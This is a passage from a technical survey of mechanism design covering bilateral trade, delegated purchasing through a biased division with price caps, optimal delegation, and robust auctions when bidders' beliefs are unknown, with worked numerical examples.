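Their Proposition 5 covers partners whose values come from the same distribution but whose shares differ. If high values are more common than low ones, so that the density rises, the minority owner should make the offer. If the density falls, the majority owner should. A larger share for the proposer lowers the subsidy the agent needs at a rate equal to the average value $\mu$. It raises the subsidy the proposer needs at a rate equal to the value of his most reluctant type, which is $F^{-1}(r_1)$. The best share for the proposer equates the two, so it is $F(\mu)$. (The printed proposition gives $F^{-1}(\mu)$, but the condition in its proof is $F^{-1}(r)=\mu$.)

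With $F(x)=x^2$, for example, the average value is $2/3$ and the proposer's best share is $4/9$. If one partner owns a quarter of the asset and the other owns three quarters, the subsidy is 0.050 when the smaller owner makes the offer and about 0.066 when the larger owner does. So it is not always best for a founder with a large stake to propose the terms.

### One seller and one buyer

In an ordinary sale, the seller owns the whole good. Suppose the seller's cost $c$ of giving it up and the buyer's value $v$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Trading whenever $v>c$ would bring an average gain of $1/6$. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism with BIC, interim participation and a balanced budget can achieve that gain. Their theorem holds whenever the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them can occur. It can fail when there are only a few possible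 values. In their example, the seller's cost is 1 or 4, the buyer's value is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 is efficient.

In the uniform case, the payoff formula gives the buyer at least $1-v$ on average for each trade and the seller at least $c$. The trade creates only $v-c$, so averaged over all trades that take place,

$$v-c\;\ge\;(1-v)+c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad v-c\;\ge\;\tfrac12.$$

Efficient trade fails this condition because its average gain per trade is only $1/3$. The best remedy is to drop the least valuable trades. If trade requires $v$ to exceed $c$ by at least $d$, the average gain per trade is $(1+2d)/3$, which reaches $1/2$ at $d=1/4$. The parties then trade with probability $9/32$, and their expected gain is $9/64$.

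Chatterjee and Samuelson had already found a game with this outcome. The buyer and seller each write down a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two. In equilibrium the seller writes $\tfrac23c+\tfrac14$ and the buyer writes $\tfrac23v+\tfrac1{12}$, so they trade exactly when $v$ exceeds $c$ by more than $1/4$.

Requiring DSIC for both traders is much more restrictive. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, found that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms in which each trader has a dominant strategy. A price $p$ leads to trade with probability $p(1-p)$, and the average gain per trade is $1/2$, so the expected gain is $p(1-p)/2$. This is highest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $1/8$, and choosing the price at random can't improve on it.

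Posted prices lose this special status if the budget may run a surplus. In *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, Schwartz and Wen (2018) give a bargaining problem where a mechanism that sometimes removes money yields more gains than any posted price. In *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021) prove that even when several goods are traded, posted prices are the only deterministic mechanisms that satisfy exact budget balance, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility and ex-post participation.

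### Why the Bayesian optimum cannot survive the seller's offer

When the seller is the intermediary, Theorem 1 requires only BIC and interim participation for him, but DSIC and ex-post participation for the buyer. The results for delegated trade below are calculations from these conditions.

Suppose the principal wants trade whenever $v\ge c+1/4$. A seller with cost zero must then sell to every buyer whose value is at least $1/4$. Let $f$ be what he collects from a buyer who doesn't buy. DSIC sets the payment from a buyer who does buy at $f+1/4$. Since three quarters of buyers buy, his average receipts are

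$$f+\frac34\cdot\frac14=f+\frac3{16}.$$

Honesty requires more than this. A seller with cost $s$ trades with probability $3/4-s$, so the payoff formula gives the zero-cost seller at least

$$\int_0^{3/4}\Big(\frac34-s\Big)ds=\frac9{32}.$$

He would therefore have to charge buyers who receive nothing a fee of at least $9/32-3/16=3/32$, because otherwise he would gain by overstating his cost. But a buyer who sees such a menu refuses to participate, so no delegated contract can implement the Bayesian optimum.

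A buyer who had to commit before seeing the menu would accept the fee. Under the same rule, sellers with costs between $1/4$ and $3/4$ would pay buyers instead of charging them, and averaged over all sellers the fees and payments cancel exactly. But because the buyer can wait to see the menu before deciding, the principal cannot use the fees to finance the payments.

### What delegated trade can achieve

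The principal can keep the payments to buyers and drop the fees. She may not need the payments either, since she could let the seller choose from a set of prices instead.

Let $P(c)$ be the probability that a seller with cost $c$ sells, which means that his price is $1-P(c)$. Let $g(c)$ be what he pays the buyer whether or not she buys. His expected profit is

$$U(c)=P(c)\big(1-c-P(c)\big)-g(c),$$

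and the buyer expects $P(c)^2/2+g(c)$. Add the two and use the equation for $U$ to replace $P^2$. The average total gain is then

$$\frac12\int_0^1\big[U(c)+(1-c)P(c)+g(c)\big]dc=\frac12\big(U(0)+\bar g\big),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average payment to the buyer. The equality holds because BIC makes $U$ fall at the rate $P$, so the first two terms in the integral add up to the rate at which $(1-c)U(c)$ falls.

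If the seller only names a price, $\bar g$ is zero. A zero-cost seller can earn at most $1/4$, by charging $1/2$, so the average gain is at most $1/8$ for any set of permitted prices. In this example, a price cap, a list of several prices and complete freedom to choose the price do no better than one posted price. To do better, the principal must make some sellers pay buyers who might not buy.

The following scheme does this:

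1. A seller with a cost below $1/4$ charges $1/2$ and makes no other payment.
2. A seller with a cost between $1/4$ and $3/4$ charges $c+1/4$. He also pays the buyer $z(\tfrac14-\tfrac z2)$, where $z=\tfrac34-c$, whether or not she buys.
3. A seller with a higher cost does not trade.

A buyer accepts a price of $c+1/4$ with probability $z$, so the seller is in effect choosing a probability $z$ between 0 and $1/2$, at a price of $1-z$. The payment is never negative in this range, so the buyer always participates. If the seller's true cost is $c$, his expected profit is

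$$z(1-z-c)-z\Big(\frac14-\frac z2\Big)=z\Big(\frac34-c\Big)-\frac{z^2}{2}.$$

Without a limit on $z$, this would be largest at $z=3/4-c$. Sellers with costs between $1/4$ and $3/4$ therefore choose the terms meant for them. Those with lower costs would like to sell more often but can go no higher than $z=1/2$, where the price is $1/2$ and the payment is zero. Those with higher costs choose $z=0$.

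For example, a seller with cost 0.5 has $z=1/4$. He asks 0.75 and pays the buyer $1/32$. The buyer accepts the price with probability $1/4$, so the seller's expected profit is $1/16$ before the payment and $1/32$ after it.

To find the total gain, note that a zero-cost seller earns $1/4$, and that the average payment to the buyer is

$$\bar g=\int_0^{1/2}z\Big(\frac14-\frac z2\Big)dz=\frac1{96}.$$

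The average gain is therefore $\tfrac12(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{96})=25/192$, or about 0.1302. The payments are tiny, but they change which trades take place. A seller with cost 0.6 never trades under a posted price of $1/2$, but here he sells to any buyer who values the good at 0.85 or more.

### The best delegated rule

The scheme is not quite optimal. Replace $1/4$ by a number $k$, so that sellers with costs between $1-3k$ and $1-k$ charge $c+k$ and pay $z(k-\tfrac z2)$, where $z=1-k-c$. Sellers with lower costs charge $1-2k$. The same steps now give an average gain of

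$$\frac12\Big(2k(1-2k)+\frac{2k^3}{3}\Big)=k-2k^2+\frac{k^3}{3}.$$

The slope of the average gain with respect to $k$ is $1-4k+k^2$, which is zero at $k=2-\sqrt3$, or about 0.268. The low-cost sellers then charge about 0.464, the cutoffs are about 0.196 and 0.732, and the average gain is $2\sqrt3-\tfrac{10}{3}$, or about 0.1308.

No other delegated rule does better. For any given chance of selling, both the total gain and the seller's revenue are highest if he sells to the buyers with the highest values. The average gain is therefore at most the average of $(1-c)P(c)-P(c)^2/2$. The zero-cost seller can collect at most $P(0)(1-P(0))$, since he can't charge a fee, and honesty requires that he expect at least $\int_0^1P(s)\,ds$. The first quantity is thus at least as large as the second. Adding $k$ times the difference to the average gain gives an upper bound for every delegated rule:

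$$k\,P(0)\big(1-P(0)\big)+\int_0^1\Big[(1-k-c)P(c)-\frac{P(c)^2}{2}\Big]dc.$$

Write $p$ for $P(0)$. BIC requires that $P(c)$ never rise with cost, so it can't exceed $p$. The integral is then largest if $P(c)$ equals $1-k-c$, except that it stays at $p$ where this number is above $p$ and at zero where it is negative. With that choice, for $p$ up to $1-k$, raising $p$ increases the bound at the rate

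$$k(1-2p)+\frac{(1-k-p)^2}{2}.$$

The rate falls as $p$ rises, and for $k=2-\sqrt3$ it is zero at $p=2k$. Once $p$ exceeds $1-k$, the bound only declines. The scheme uses the probabilities that maximize the bound. It gives the zero-cost seller no more than is needed for honest reporting, so its gain equals the bound.

Reversing the roles changes nothing here, because a buyer with value $v$ is in the same position as a seller with cost $1-v$. The arrangements compare as follows:

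| Arrangement | Average gain | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|
| First best | 1/6 ≈ 0.1667 | 100% |
| Best under BIC for both | 9/64 ≈ 0.1406 | 84.4% |
| Best delegated rule | 0.1308 | 78.5% |
| Delegated rule with $k=1/4$ | 25/192 ≈ 0.1302 | 78.1% |
| One posted price | 1/8 = 0.125 | 75% |

Delegation loses 0.0099 of the Bayesian gains, about 63% of the gap between Bayesian and dominant-strategy mechanisms. A principal who knew only that gap and used it to estimate the loss would have overestimated the loss by more than half.

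### Guarantees for other distributions

With uniform values a posted price does nearly as well as the best delegated rule, but this can change completely under other distributions. Dobzinski and Shaulker cite a result of Blumrosen and Dobzinski that no fixed price can guarantee any constant fraction of the possible gains from trade. (The guarantee of up to 73.81% mentioned earlier concerned welfare, which also counts what the good is worth to a seller who keeps it.)

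An example shows why. Pick a large number $n$. Let the buyer's value be at least $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, and let the seller's cost be at most $x$ with probability $e^{x-n}$, for $x$ between 0 and $n$. At any fixed price $p$, both accept with probability $e^{-p}\times e^{p-n}=e^{-n}$. The buyers who accept value the good at less than $p+1$ on average, and the sellers who accept have an average cost above $p-1$, so the average gain is less than $2e^{-n}$. The first best is

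$$\int_0^n\Pr(c\le t)\,\Pr(v\ge t)\,dt=n\,e^{-n}.$$

A fixed price therefore achieves less than $2/n$ of the first best, or less than 10% for $n=20$, because good trades occur at many different price levels and a single price allows only those near it. A seller who names his own price can base it on his cost $c$. He asks for $c+1$ except near the top of the range, and for $n=20$ his offers achieve about 73% of the first best.

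A fixed price captures much of the gains from trade when both sides are likely to accept it. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved that a fixed price loses at most half the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) generalizes this result by showing that if the buyer and seller each accept a given price with probability at least $q$, that price achieves at least a fraction $q$ of the first-best gains.

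A principal who knows the distributions can instead choose which party makes an unrestricted offer. The better choice always achieves at least half the gains from trade of the best centralized mechanism. In any balanced mechanism, the gains from trade are the seller's payoff plus the buyer's. Neither party can expect more than he or she would earn by making the offer, and that profit is at most the total gain from the offer. The gains from the two offers therefore add up to at least the gains from the best mechanism, so at least one offer must yield half of those gains or more. Choosing the proposer by coin toss has the same guarantee, which Shang and Chen (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, trace to Brüstle, Cai, Wu and Zhao.

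Guarantees relative to the first best took longer to find. Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved the first constant guarantee, 1/8.23 or about 12%, in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021). Fei soon raised it to about 31.8%, and Jo raised it very slightly to $1/\pi$ in *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026). Bei, Wu and Zhou have since reached $1/e$, or about 36.8%. These guarantees hold for the coin toss and therefore also for the better of the two offers.

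Shang and Chen construct distributions under which the coin toss achieves only about 43.7% of the first best. That limit doesn't carry over to the better offer, which may do more than the average of the two. But the better offer can't guarantee more than 50%, because Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that even the best centralized mechanism can guarantee only that much. The worst-case share from choosing the right proposer is therefore between 36.8% and 50% of the first best, compared with exactly 50% for a principal who hears from both traders.

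## Buying through a division that overspends

An organization that buys supplies through one of its own divisions cares how much the division pays, because the money is the organization's. In the trading problems above, by contrast, the principal did not mind which trader ended up with the money. Thereze and Vaidya study a division that knows how useful a purchase would be but is too willing to pay for it. A legislature that buys through an expert agency may have this problem, and so may a company whose regional offices choose their own suppliers.

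### The division and the supplier

The organization is the principal, the division is the intermediary and the supplier is the agent. The division privately learns the benefit $b$ of each unit, a number between 0 and 1 with distribution $F$ and density $f$. The supplier privately knows her type $s$, and producing $q$ units costs her $c(s,q)$. If she delivers $q$ units for a payment $t$, the payoffs are

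$$\text{organization: } v(b)\,q-t,\qquad \text{division: } b\,q-t,\qquad \text{supplier: } t-c(s,q).$$

The organization's value for a unit, $v(b)$, is never more than $b$. The division may overvalue purchases because it ignores what else the organization could have done with the money, or because the supplier pays kickbacks. No money passes between the organization and the division, so the organization cannot charge the division for overspending and can only restrict the menus the division may offer.

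A simple case, calculated from the model, shows what restrictions can achieve. Let $b$ and the supplier's cost per unit be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, let the division buy at most one unit, and let $v(b)=b/2$. The supplier accepts a price $p$ with probability $p$, so an unrestricted division expects to gain $(b-p)p$, which it maximizes by offering $p=b/2$. This price equals the unit's value to the organization, so the organization gains nothing, whatever $b$ is.

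Now suppose the organization forbids prices above $\bar p$. A division with $b$ below $2\bar p$ offers $b/2$ as before, and the organization still gains nothing. A division with a higher $b$ offers $\bar p$, and the organization expects to gain $\bar p\,(b/2-\bar p)$. Its average gain over all values of $b$ is

$$\int_{2\bar p}^1\bar p\Big(\frac b2-\bar p\Big)db=\bar p\Big(\frac12-\bar p\Big)^2.$$

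The organization earns the most, $1/54$ or about 0.0185, when the cap is $\bar p=1/6$. This cap binds on divisions with $b$ above $1/3$. If the organization could buy directly but knew nothing about $b$, it would value a unit at $1/4$ on average, offer $1/8$ and earn $1/64$, or about 0.0156. With the cap, the organization therefore gains more from the division's knowledge than it loses to the division's overspending.

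### The best restriction

The organization could restrict the division in other ways, such as permitting only a few prices or requiring it to pay suppliers who deliver nothing, as the best delegated rule for bilateral trade did. Thereze and Vaidya's Proposition 1 implies that no such restriction would improve on the cap.

Let $C_b$ be the menu that a division with benefit $b$ would offer if it were free to choose. According to the proposition, the organization does best to permit the menus $C_b$ for every $b$ from 0 up to some cutoff $\hat b$ below 1. Divisions below the cutoff use their preferred menus, and all those above it use $C_{\hat b}$. The result requires that

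- the ratio $(1-F)/f$ decreases with $b$,
- the gap $b-v(b)$ is positive for some $b$ and never shrinks as $b$ rises, and
- $b$ is independent of the supplier's type, and the division's preferred menu for each $b$ is bounded and essentially unique.

The result assumes very little about the supplier. Her costs need not be convex, and her type need not be a single number. The result also holds when several suppliers compete in an auction.

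The organization limits which menus the division may use but has no reason to alter the menus themselves, because both want to spend as little as possible for any given average quantity. The cheapest menu that buys a given average quantity also maximizes the average of $\lambda q-t$ for some number $\lambda$, so a division with benefit $\lambda$ prefers it. A limit on the quantity in each contract, by contrast, could force every division to abandon its preferred menu.

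### How the proof works

By Theorem 1, the supplier must be willing to participate and report honestly for every $b$. Thereze and Vaidya first replace these constraints with a single limit on the division's payoff. Let $U(b)$ be what the division expects under the organization's rule, and $U^*(b)$ what it would expect if it were unrestricted. An unrestricted division could offer any menu that the rule permits, so

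$$U(b)\le U^*(b)\quad\text{for every } b.$$

The organization's best result under this limit alone is an upper bound on what it can achieve, since the supplier's actual constraints may rule out more.

The problem now has only one dimension. Because the payoffs are linear, nothing matters except the average quantity $Q(b)$ and the average spending $T(b)$ for each $b$. BIC for the division means that $Q$ never falls as $b$ rises and that $U$ grows at the rate $Q$. A division with $b=0$ gains nothing from buying, so $U(0)=0$. The organization's payoff equals the division's payoff minus the amount by which the division overvalues its purchases:

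$$v(b)Q(b)-T(b)=U(b)-\big(b-v(b)\big)Q(b).$$

Averaging over $b$ and writing $U$ in terms of $Q$ gives

$$\int_0^1 J(b)\,Q(b)\,db,\qquad J(b)=1-F(b)-\big(b-v(b)\big)f(b).$$

A larger purchase at some $b$ raises the payoff of every division with a higher $b$, which accounts for the term $1-F(b)$. The last term subtracts the overvaluation at $b$ itself. In the uniform example, $J(b)=1-\tfrac32b$.

Under the conditions of the proposition, $J$ starts out positive, decreases for as long as it is positive, and never becomes positive again. Where $J$ is negative, the organization would like to buy as little as possible. But $Q$ can't fall, so the best it can do is to hold the quantity constant. Where $J$ is positive, a purchase is worth more to the organization at a lower $b$, so it would like to shift quantity towards low values of $b$. The limit on the division's payoff restricts how far it can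 go:

$$\int_0^b Q(r)\,dr\le\int_0^b Q^*(r)\,dr,$$

where $Q^*$ is the average quantity that an unrestricted division buys. The best rule therefore follows $Q^*$ from $b=0$ up to the cutoff and stays flat from there on. The limit binds below the cutoff and is slack above it. The organization can achieve exactly this by permitting the menus up to $C_{\hat b}$, so the upper bound is attainable.

Raising the cutoff slightly increases the purchases of every division above it. At the best cutoff, the gains and losses from doing so cancel, which means that the integral of $J$ from $\hat b$ to 1 is zero. Substituting for $J$ and rearranging gives

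$$\hat b=\mathbb E\big[v(b)\mid b\ge\hat b\big].$$

The capped divisions thus offer the menu that the organization would itself choose if it knew only that $b$ was at least $\hat b$. In the example, the average of $b/2$ above the cutoff is $(1+\hat b)/4$, which equals $\hat b$ at $1/3$. This condition does not depend on the supplier's costs, so if they changed, the organization would keep the cutoff at $1/3$, but the corresponding price would change.

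### Intervals of permitted choices

Economists have studied similar limits since 1977, when Holmström analysed a principal who lets a better-informed but biased subordinate choose from a set of permitted decisions and cannot tie payments to the choice. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, report that he solved examples in which the permitted set had to be a single interval. For one case with quadratic payoffs, he proved that no other set does better. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, gave general conditions under which an interval is optimal and found that they hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

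Amador and Bagwell extended the theory beyond quadratic payoffs and used it to explain why members of the World Trade Organization commit to maximum tariffs but often charge less. In the model, a government sets its tariff at the cap when it is under strong political pressure to protect an industry, and below the cap when it is under little pressure.

The condition for the best cutoff also has a counterpart in this theory. In *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the best cap for an informed subordinate is the principal's favourite decision given that the state is high enough for the cap to bind. In Liang's model, for example, an agent with a bias of 0.2 reaches the cap of 0.8 when the state is above 0.6. The principal's favourite action is then the average of those states, which is also 0.8.

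The subordinate in these models chooses a single number, but a division that buys from a supplier chooses a menu. Proposition 1 therefore permits an interval of menus, ordered by the benefit at which the division prefers them. Its proof resembles a result in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner 2022), which studies an agent who makes several decisions at once. Kleiner shows that a rule can give the agent any payoff that is a convex function of his type and never exceeds what he would get with full discretion. This upper limit holds in Kleiner's model because the principal cannot pay the agent, while the limit in Thereze and Vaidya's model holds because the supplier chooses from the division's menu. A centralized mechanism can exceed Thereze and Vaidya's limit.

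Price regulation offers the closest comparison. Alonso and Matouschek found conditions under which a regulator who does not know a monopolist's costs should cap its price and otherwise let it choose. Their cap makes a firm with high costs sell at a loss. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) lets the firm shut down instead. If the regulator wants every type of firm to operate, the cap must then be high enough for the type with the highest costs to break even. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) also finds that the right to exit raises the optimal cap, for linear demand and a single-peaked distribution of costs. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou, 2025) considers a regulator who can tax sales but not subsidize them, and gives conditions under which the best policy is a gradual cap that leaves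 prices below a benchmark untaxed and taxes higher prices at increasing rates.

The best permitted set is not always an interval. In Ball and Gao's main model, a subordinate must first pay to learn the state. The principal may forbid the decisions around the one the subordinate would make without learning it, so that staying uninformed leaves him worse off. When the subordinate's bias is small, the best permitted set always has this gap. Thereze and Vaidya assume that the division already knows $b$, so their result does not cover a division that has to be induced to find out.

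Separate intervals can also fail when there are several decisions. In one of Kleiner's examples, an agent makes two decisions and prefers each to be higher than the principal would like, by the same amount. If this bias is large enough, the principal gains nothing by delegating either decision separately, but she still gains by fixing their sum and letting the agent choose the difference. With two informed agents, the interval for one may have to depend on what the other reports. Gan, Hu and Weng (2022), in *Optimal Contingent Delegation*, prove that without money, every deterministic DSIC rule in their setting gives each agent a permitted set that varies with the other's report. They find that a headquarters that wants two divisions to coordinate should give both less discretion as coordination becomes more important.

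### Limits on contracts instead of menus

To enforce Proposition 1 directly, the organization must see the whole menu. It can give the division more freedom by permitting any menu whose average quantity or average spending is no greater than that of $C_{\hat b}$. In the uniform example, the limit on average spending would be $1/36$, since one supplier in six accepts a price of $1/6$. But the organization would still need to know the menu to predict the division's average spending.

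A limit on individual contracts is easier to check, because the organization needs to see only the contract the supplier signs. Let $\tau(q)$ be the highest price that any permitted menu lists for $q$ units or fewer. The organization announces this schedule of maximum prices, and the division may combine any contracts that satisfy it. In the uniform example, the schedule is a maximum price of $1/6$ for the unit, so the price cap is already a limit on contracts.

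When quantities vary, the division may be able to get around the schedule by leaving contracts out. Suppose the schedule allows \$80 for one unit and \$160 for two, and a supplier's first unit costs it $s$ dollars and its second $2s$. If the division offers both contracts, suppliers with $s$ up to 40 deliver two units and those between 40 and 80 deliver one. If it offers only the larger contract, suppliers deliver two units when $3s$ is at most 160, which means $s$ is at most about 53. Suppliers between 40 and 53 then deliver two units instead of one, and those between 53 and 80 deliver none. If most suppliers have $s$ near 50, the division buys more than the organization intended.

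Thereze and Vaidya's Proposition 2 gives conditions under which this trick is not worthwhile. The supplier's cost must have the form $s\,k(q)$, where $s$ lies between some positive number and 1 and $k$ is strictly convex, with a marginal cost that starts at zero and grows without limit. The density of $s$ must also be increasing, so expensive suppliers are more common than cheap ones. The maximum prices then produce the same outcomes as the restriction on menus.

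The proof uses the fact that under the schedule, no supplier can earn more than she would from $C_{\hat b}$. With an increasing density, $C_{\hat b}$ buys the largest average quantity that this limit on her earnings allows. A division above the cutoff would like to buy more, but no permitted combination of contracts lets it. Divisions below the cutoff can offer their preferred menus, so they have no reason to leave anything out, whatever the density.

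### What a mediator could add

In the uniform example, a centralized mechanism earns more than $1/54$. If the organization knew $b$, it would offer the supplier a price of $b/4$, half of what the unit is worth to it. It would gain $b^2/16$, which averages $1/48$. It can earn as much without knowing $b$ if it hears from the division and the supplier separately.

Suppose the organization asks the division for $b$ and offers the supplier a quarter of the reported value. A division that reports $b'$ buys with probability $b'/4$ and expects to gain $bb'/4-b'^2/16$, which is largest at $b'=2b$, so it exaggerates. For the division to report truthfully, the organization must let average spending rise twice as fast with the report, as $b'^2/8$ minus a constant. The division's payoff is then $bb'/4-b'^2/8$ plus the constant, which is largest at $b'=b$. The extra money has to go to the supplier, because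 no money can pass between the organization and the division.

A supplier with cost $s$ below $1/4$ produces whenever $b$ is at least $4s$. By the payoff formula, she must receive $(1-16s^2)/8$ on average, and a supplier with a higher cost never produces and must receive zero on average. The following payment gives both parties the right averages:

$$t(b,s)=\frac{b^2}8-\frac1{24}+\max\Big\{\frac{1-16s^2}8,\,0\Big\}.$$

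The term $b^2/8$ averages $1/24$, so the first two terms cancel for a supplier who does not know $b$. The organization spends $1/48$ on average and receives goods worth $1/24$, for a net gain of $1/48$.

A supplier who never produces pays $1/24$ when $b=0$ and receives $1/12$ when $b=1$. She breaks even on average, so she is willing to join before she learns $b$. Under delegation she would see the menu before deciding whether to join, and she would refuse whenever $b$ was below about 0.58, because she would have to pay despite delivering nothing.

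A different scheme halves these payments and has the same average gain. The organization offers the supplier $b/4$ for the unit and adds a flat amount of $b^2/16-1/48$, whether or not she delivers. The flat amount does not depend on her report, so honesty is now a dominant strategy for her. The only obstacle is her right to refuse after seeing the terms. If the flat amount were $b^2/16$, without the $1/48$ deduction, she would always accept, but the organization's average gain would fall to zero.

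Delegation costs the organization $1/48-1/54=1/432$, or one ninth of what it could earn with a mediator. The equivalence theorem does not remove this loss, even though types are independent and payoffs are linear, because every payment to the supplier also counts against the division and nobody else can absorb the difference. If the division also needed a dominant strategy, Hagerty and Rogerson's result implies that the organization could only fix a price in advance. The best such price is about 0.15 and earns about 0.0175. The loss from delegation is therefore about 70% of the gap between the Bayesian and the dominant-strategy optimum.

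How much delegation costs depends on how far the two sides disagree. If the organization values a unit at $\alpha b$, the same steps put the cutoff at $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, and delegation loses a share

$$\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha}\Big)^2$$

of the centralized gain:

| Organization's value | Price cap | Unrestricted division | Best delegated rule | Centralized mechanism | Share lost by delegating |
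|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b/4$ | 0.071 | −0.0417 | 0.0043 | 0.0052 | 18.4% |
| $b/2$ | 0.167 | 0 | 0.0185 | 0.0208 | 11.1% |
| $3b/4$ | 0.300 | 0.0417 | 0.0450 | 0.0469 | 4.0% |

The share lost is always less than a quarter, however much the division overvalues its purchases. When the disagreement is large, the organization gains much more by capping the division's price than it could by adding a mediator.

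## Whether the Bayesian benchmark can be reached at all

The mediator who beat the division's price cap relied on the supplier's beliefs about the benefit $b$. If a supplier who never produces thinks that $b$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 instead of between 0 and 1, she expects to lose about 0.008, so she does not take part.

Most of the losses measured so far are the gap between delegation and a Bayesian optimum of this kind. This comparison assumes that the principal knows how types are distributed, and that all parties share her view and act on it. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Chung and Ely, 2004) traces the main objection to Robert Wilson, who wrote in 1987 that traders may all know the rules of trade, but not one another's estimates of other people's preferences. If the principal doesn't know those estimates either, she may not be able to reach the benchmark.

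### One rule for all beliefs

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, asked what a principal can implement if her rule has to work whatever the parties believe about each other. Bergemann and Morris found that asking the parties about their beliefs and using the answers does not help her if she wants one particular outcome for each combination of payoff types. The rule must then satisfy the ex-post standard, which is DSIC when values are private. A party might be certain that the other is of type $\theta_1$, and since the outcome may not vary with beliefs, honesty has to be best against each $\theta_1$ separately. The same result holds if the principal cares only about the decision and may set payments freely.

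The equivalence can fail if the principal would accept any of several outcomes, and it fails in some problems where payments must balance. The principal can then vary the outcome or the payments with the beliefs that the parties report, and no single way of setting them has to satisfy the ex-post standard. She loses this flexibility with the agent when she acts through an intermediary. The intermediary's beliefs are part of his type and may affect which menu he offers, but the agent still takes the best contract on that menu.

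A seller who wants revenue has no particular outcome in mind, and the most profitable outcome usually depends on beliefs, because she can bet against them.

### A seller who fears the worst about beliefs

Chung and Ely's seller has a reliable estimate of the bidders' values, perhaps from past auctions, but knows nothing about their beliefs. The less she knows, the more she might want to ask, even what each bidder thinks the others believe about that bidder, so a simple mechanism isn't obviously the right choice. But a dominant-strategy auction earns the same whatever the bidders believe, while a more elaborate mechanism may earn less if their beliefs are unfavorable.

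Chung and Ely proved that under a regularity condition, some set of beliefs prevents every mechanism from earning more than the best dominant-strategy auction. No mechanism can therefore guarantee more. In their example, two bidders have these values with these probabilities:

| | Bidder 1 has value 4 | Bidder 1 has value 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 has value 11 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Bidder 2 has value 5 | 3/10 | 3/10 |

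The best dominant-strategy auction sells to bidder 2 at 11 if she will pay that. If not, it sells to bidder 1 at 9 if he will pay that, and otherwise the seller keeps the good. Its expected revenue is $0.4\times11+0.3\times9=7.1$. If the bidders shared the seller's probabilities, the seller could use Cremer and McLean's bets to extract the full surplus of 8.6.

The beliefs that stop her are only slightly different. When bidder 1 has value 9, he correctly thinks that bidder 2 has the high value with probability 1/4. When he has value 4, the correct probability is 1/2, but he thinks it is 2/5, which is the probability before anyone takes his own value into account. This belief is a weighted average of the other two numbers:

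$$\tfrac25=0.6\times\tfrac12+0.4\times\tfrac14.$$

The weights are the probabilities that bidder 1 has value 4 and value 9. Suppose the seller offers the low type a bet on bidder 2's value from which she expects to gain $g$. The low type accepts only if he expects at least to break even. By the weighted average, the high type must then expect to gain at least $0.6g/0.4$, or $1.5g$, from the same bet. The high type can get this gain by claiming to be the low type, so the seller has to leave him that much to prevent the false claim. On average, she gains $0.6g$ from the low type and loses at least $0.4\times1.5g=0.6g$ to the high type.

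Bets don't help the seller sell to the low type either. Selling to bidder 1 at 4 when both values are low would bring in $0.3\times4=1.2$ on average. But a bidder with value 9 could then claim to have value 4, and deterring him costs $0.3\times5=1.5$, more than the sale brings in. A bet that made the lie less attractive to him would cost the seller as much as it saved. Bidder 2's beliefs have the same structure. With more than two values, each type believes what the seller would believe if she knew only that the bidder had that type's value or a higher one.

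Under the regularity condition, if a seller who ignored the monotonicity requirement would give a bidder the good at one value, she would also do so at every higher value. The condition holds if the bidders' values are affiliated, a strong form of positive dependence, and their distributions meet a standard hazard-rate condition. With two bidders and two values each, it holds unless one bidder's low value is above the other's high value.

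Chung and Ely also show what can happen without it. Bidder 1 values the good at 5 or 10 and bidder 2 at 2 or 4. The pairs (5, 4), (5, 2) and (10, 2) have probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The best dominant-strategy auction offers the good to bidder 1 at 10 and, if he refuses, sells it to bidder 2 at 2, which earns 6 on average. The seller would rather sell to bidder 1 at 5 when bidder 2's value is 4, but bidder 2 would then lose the good by reporting a higher value. Whatever the bidders believe, some Bayesian mechanism earns more than 6 by at least some fixed positive amount. But that mechanism may depend on the beliefs, so Chung and Ely leave open whether a seller who did not know them could guarantee more than 6.

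### How far beliefs have to differ

In the regular example, the low type of bidder 1 makes a mistake that he could not make if the bidders had a common prior. A common prior is a single probability distribution that all bidders start from and that each updates when he learns his own value. Chung and Ely prove that no common prior would have the same effect in this example. This might suggest that their result matters only to a seller whose bidders are very confused.

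Pham and Yamashita (2023), in *Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors*, show that if the seller knows only that the bidders' priors are within some distance of her own, she can guarantee no more than the best dominant-strategy revenue, however small that distance is. The result requires the same regularity condition, and it counts two priors as close if one can be turned into the other by moving each combination of values a short distance.

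In their example, two bidders each value a good at 1 or 2, and their values match with probability $2/3$. If everyone shares this prior, a second-price auction with side bets earns the whole surplus of $5/3$. Suppose instead that the bidders think that when both values are low, each is $1-\varepsilon$, and that when the values differ, they are 1 and $2-\varepsilon$. A bidder with value 1 is then certain that her rival has value $2-\varepsilon$, and a bidder with value 2 is certain that her rival also has value 2. Bidders with either of these values expect to lose their bets if the rival takes part. In equilibrium at most one bidder takes part, and a lone bidder pays nothing, so revenue falls to zero for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. The best dominant-strategy auction earns 1.5 in either case.

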